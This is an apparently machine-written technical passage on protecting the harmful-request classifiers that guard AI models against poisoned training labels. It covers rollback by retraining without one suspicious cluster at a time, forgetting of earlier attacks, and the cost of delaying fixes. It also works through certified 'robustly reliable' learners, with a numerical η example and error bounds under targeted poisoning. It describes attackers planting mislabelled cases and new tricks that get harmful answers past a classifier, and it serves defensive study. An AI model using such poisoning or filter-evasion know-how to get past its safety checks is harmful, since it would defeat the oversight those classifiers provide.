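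Rollback means returning to an earlier classifier when the new one is worse. The developer must keep every version of the classifier and record which batch, account and cluster each label came from. According to the 2019 survey, a team that starts with clean data can reject any new batch that lowers accuracy on a clean test set, but if bad labels are already mixed into the training data and nothing distinguishes them, there are far too many possible subsets to check. With 12 suspicious clusters on record, the developer can leave out one at a time and retrain only 12 times.

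Old attacks should stay in the fixed set even after people stop using them. In *Robust Active Learning (RoAL)*, Fajri, Pei and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers over ten rounds, changing the type of attack each time. In the sixth round, every method they compared became much worse at classifying altered images. They suspect the networks had forgotten what they learned from earlier attacks. Their method reduces forgetting by penalising changes to the parameters that mattered most in earlier rounds, and it classified about 11% more altered images correctly on average than each of the two best alternatives.

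Delay leaves real gaps open for longer. If a new trick gets 20 harmful answers a day past the classifier, a two-week wait lets through 280. A developer may therefore need a faster route for urgent fixes, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, followed by a full comparison. Running two classifiers on the same traffic also roughly doubles the computing power needed during the comparison.

### Robustly reliable learners

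All of these defences make attacks harder, but none guarantees that a particular verdict is correct. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* describes a classifier that can give such a guarantee for some cases. For each new case it returns a label and a number η. The label is certain to be correct if an attacker has corrupted no more than a share η of the training data and this type of classifier can represent the true boundary.

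To calculate η, the developer trains the classifier twice for each new case, once requiring it to classify the case as harmful and once as harmless, and counts each version's errors on the training data. Suppose there are 1,000 training labels, and the best version makes 12 errors when it must classify the case as harmful and 45 when it must classify it as harmless. The learner then returns "harmful" with an η of 4.4%. If at most 44 labels are wrong, the true boundary makes at most 44 errors. Every classifier with that few errors classifies the case as harmful, so the true boundary does too.

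An expert's honest mistake uses up some of this allowance, but a planted case with a correct label doesn't, because the true boundary classifies it correctly. Experts who are wrong 5% of the time would produce about 50 wrong labels in 1,000, which is more than the guarantee allows even without an attacker. An extended version of the method tolerates some ordinary error but gives confident answers on fewer cases.

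The guarantee also weakens quickly as the data becomes more complex. For a flat boundary through cases spread evenly in a ball with d dimensions, with 1% of a large training set corrupted, the share of cases that get a confident answer is at least:

1 − π√d × 0.021

With nine dimensions, this is 80%. It reaches zero at about 230 dimensions, so the formula no longer guarantees anything. The largest embeddings in the study by Réveillard and colleagues had 4,096 dimensions.

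Large neural networks are also a problem because they are so flexible that, for nearly every new request, one accurate network would classify it as harmful and another as harmless. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (2024) addresses this by measuring how complex a classifier has to be. A developer can trust the label if it accepts a limit on the number of corrupted cases and considers any classifier above a certain complexity unnatural. That complexity threshold is hard to set for a biology policy with many exceptions, because the correct boundary may be complex too.

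*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) gives a looser result that is easier to use. Let L be the classifier's ordinary error rate and λ the average chance that an attacker could change its prediction on a case. Then:

the larger of λ and L ≤ error under attack ≤ λ + L

If L is 3% and λ is 2%, the error under attack is between 3% and 5%. Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, because it covers every corruption the attacker could choose, but the 12 retrainings described above give a rough idea. If leaving out one cluster of ten labels changes many verdicts, the classifier depends too heavily on that cluster.

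For active learning, the robustly reliable method goes through the pool in order and requests a label only when sufficiently accurate classifiers disagree about a case. If all the planted cases come first, as in the worst case described earlier, the method would need 6,000 labels in this example before reaching an ordinary case. Those labels would use six months of the experts' budget, although planted cases make up only 0.06% of traffic. The method therefore saves labels only when the attacker controls a very small part of the pool.

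Even then, it can't guarantee a correct answer on cases where accurate classifiers disagree, and the paper proves that no other method can either. These are mostly the cases near the boundary, which still need an expert.
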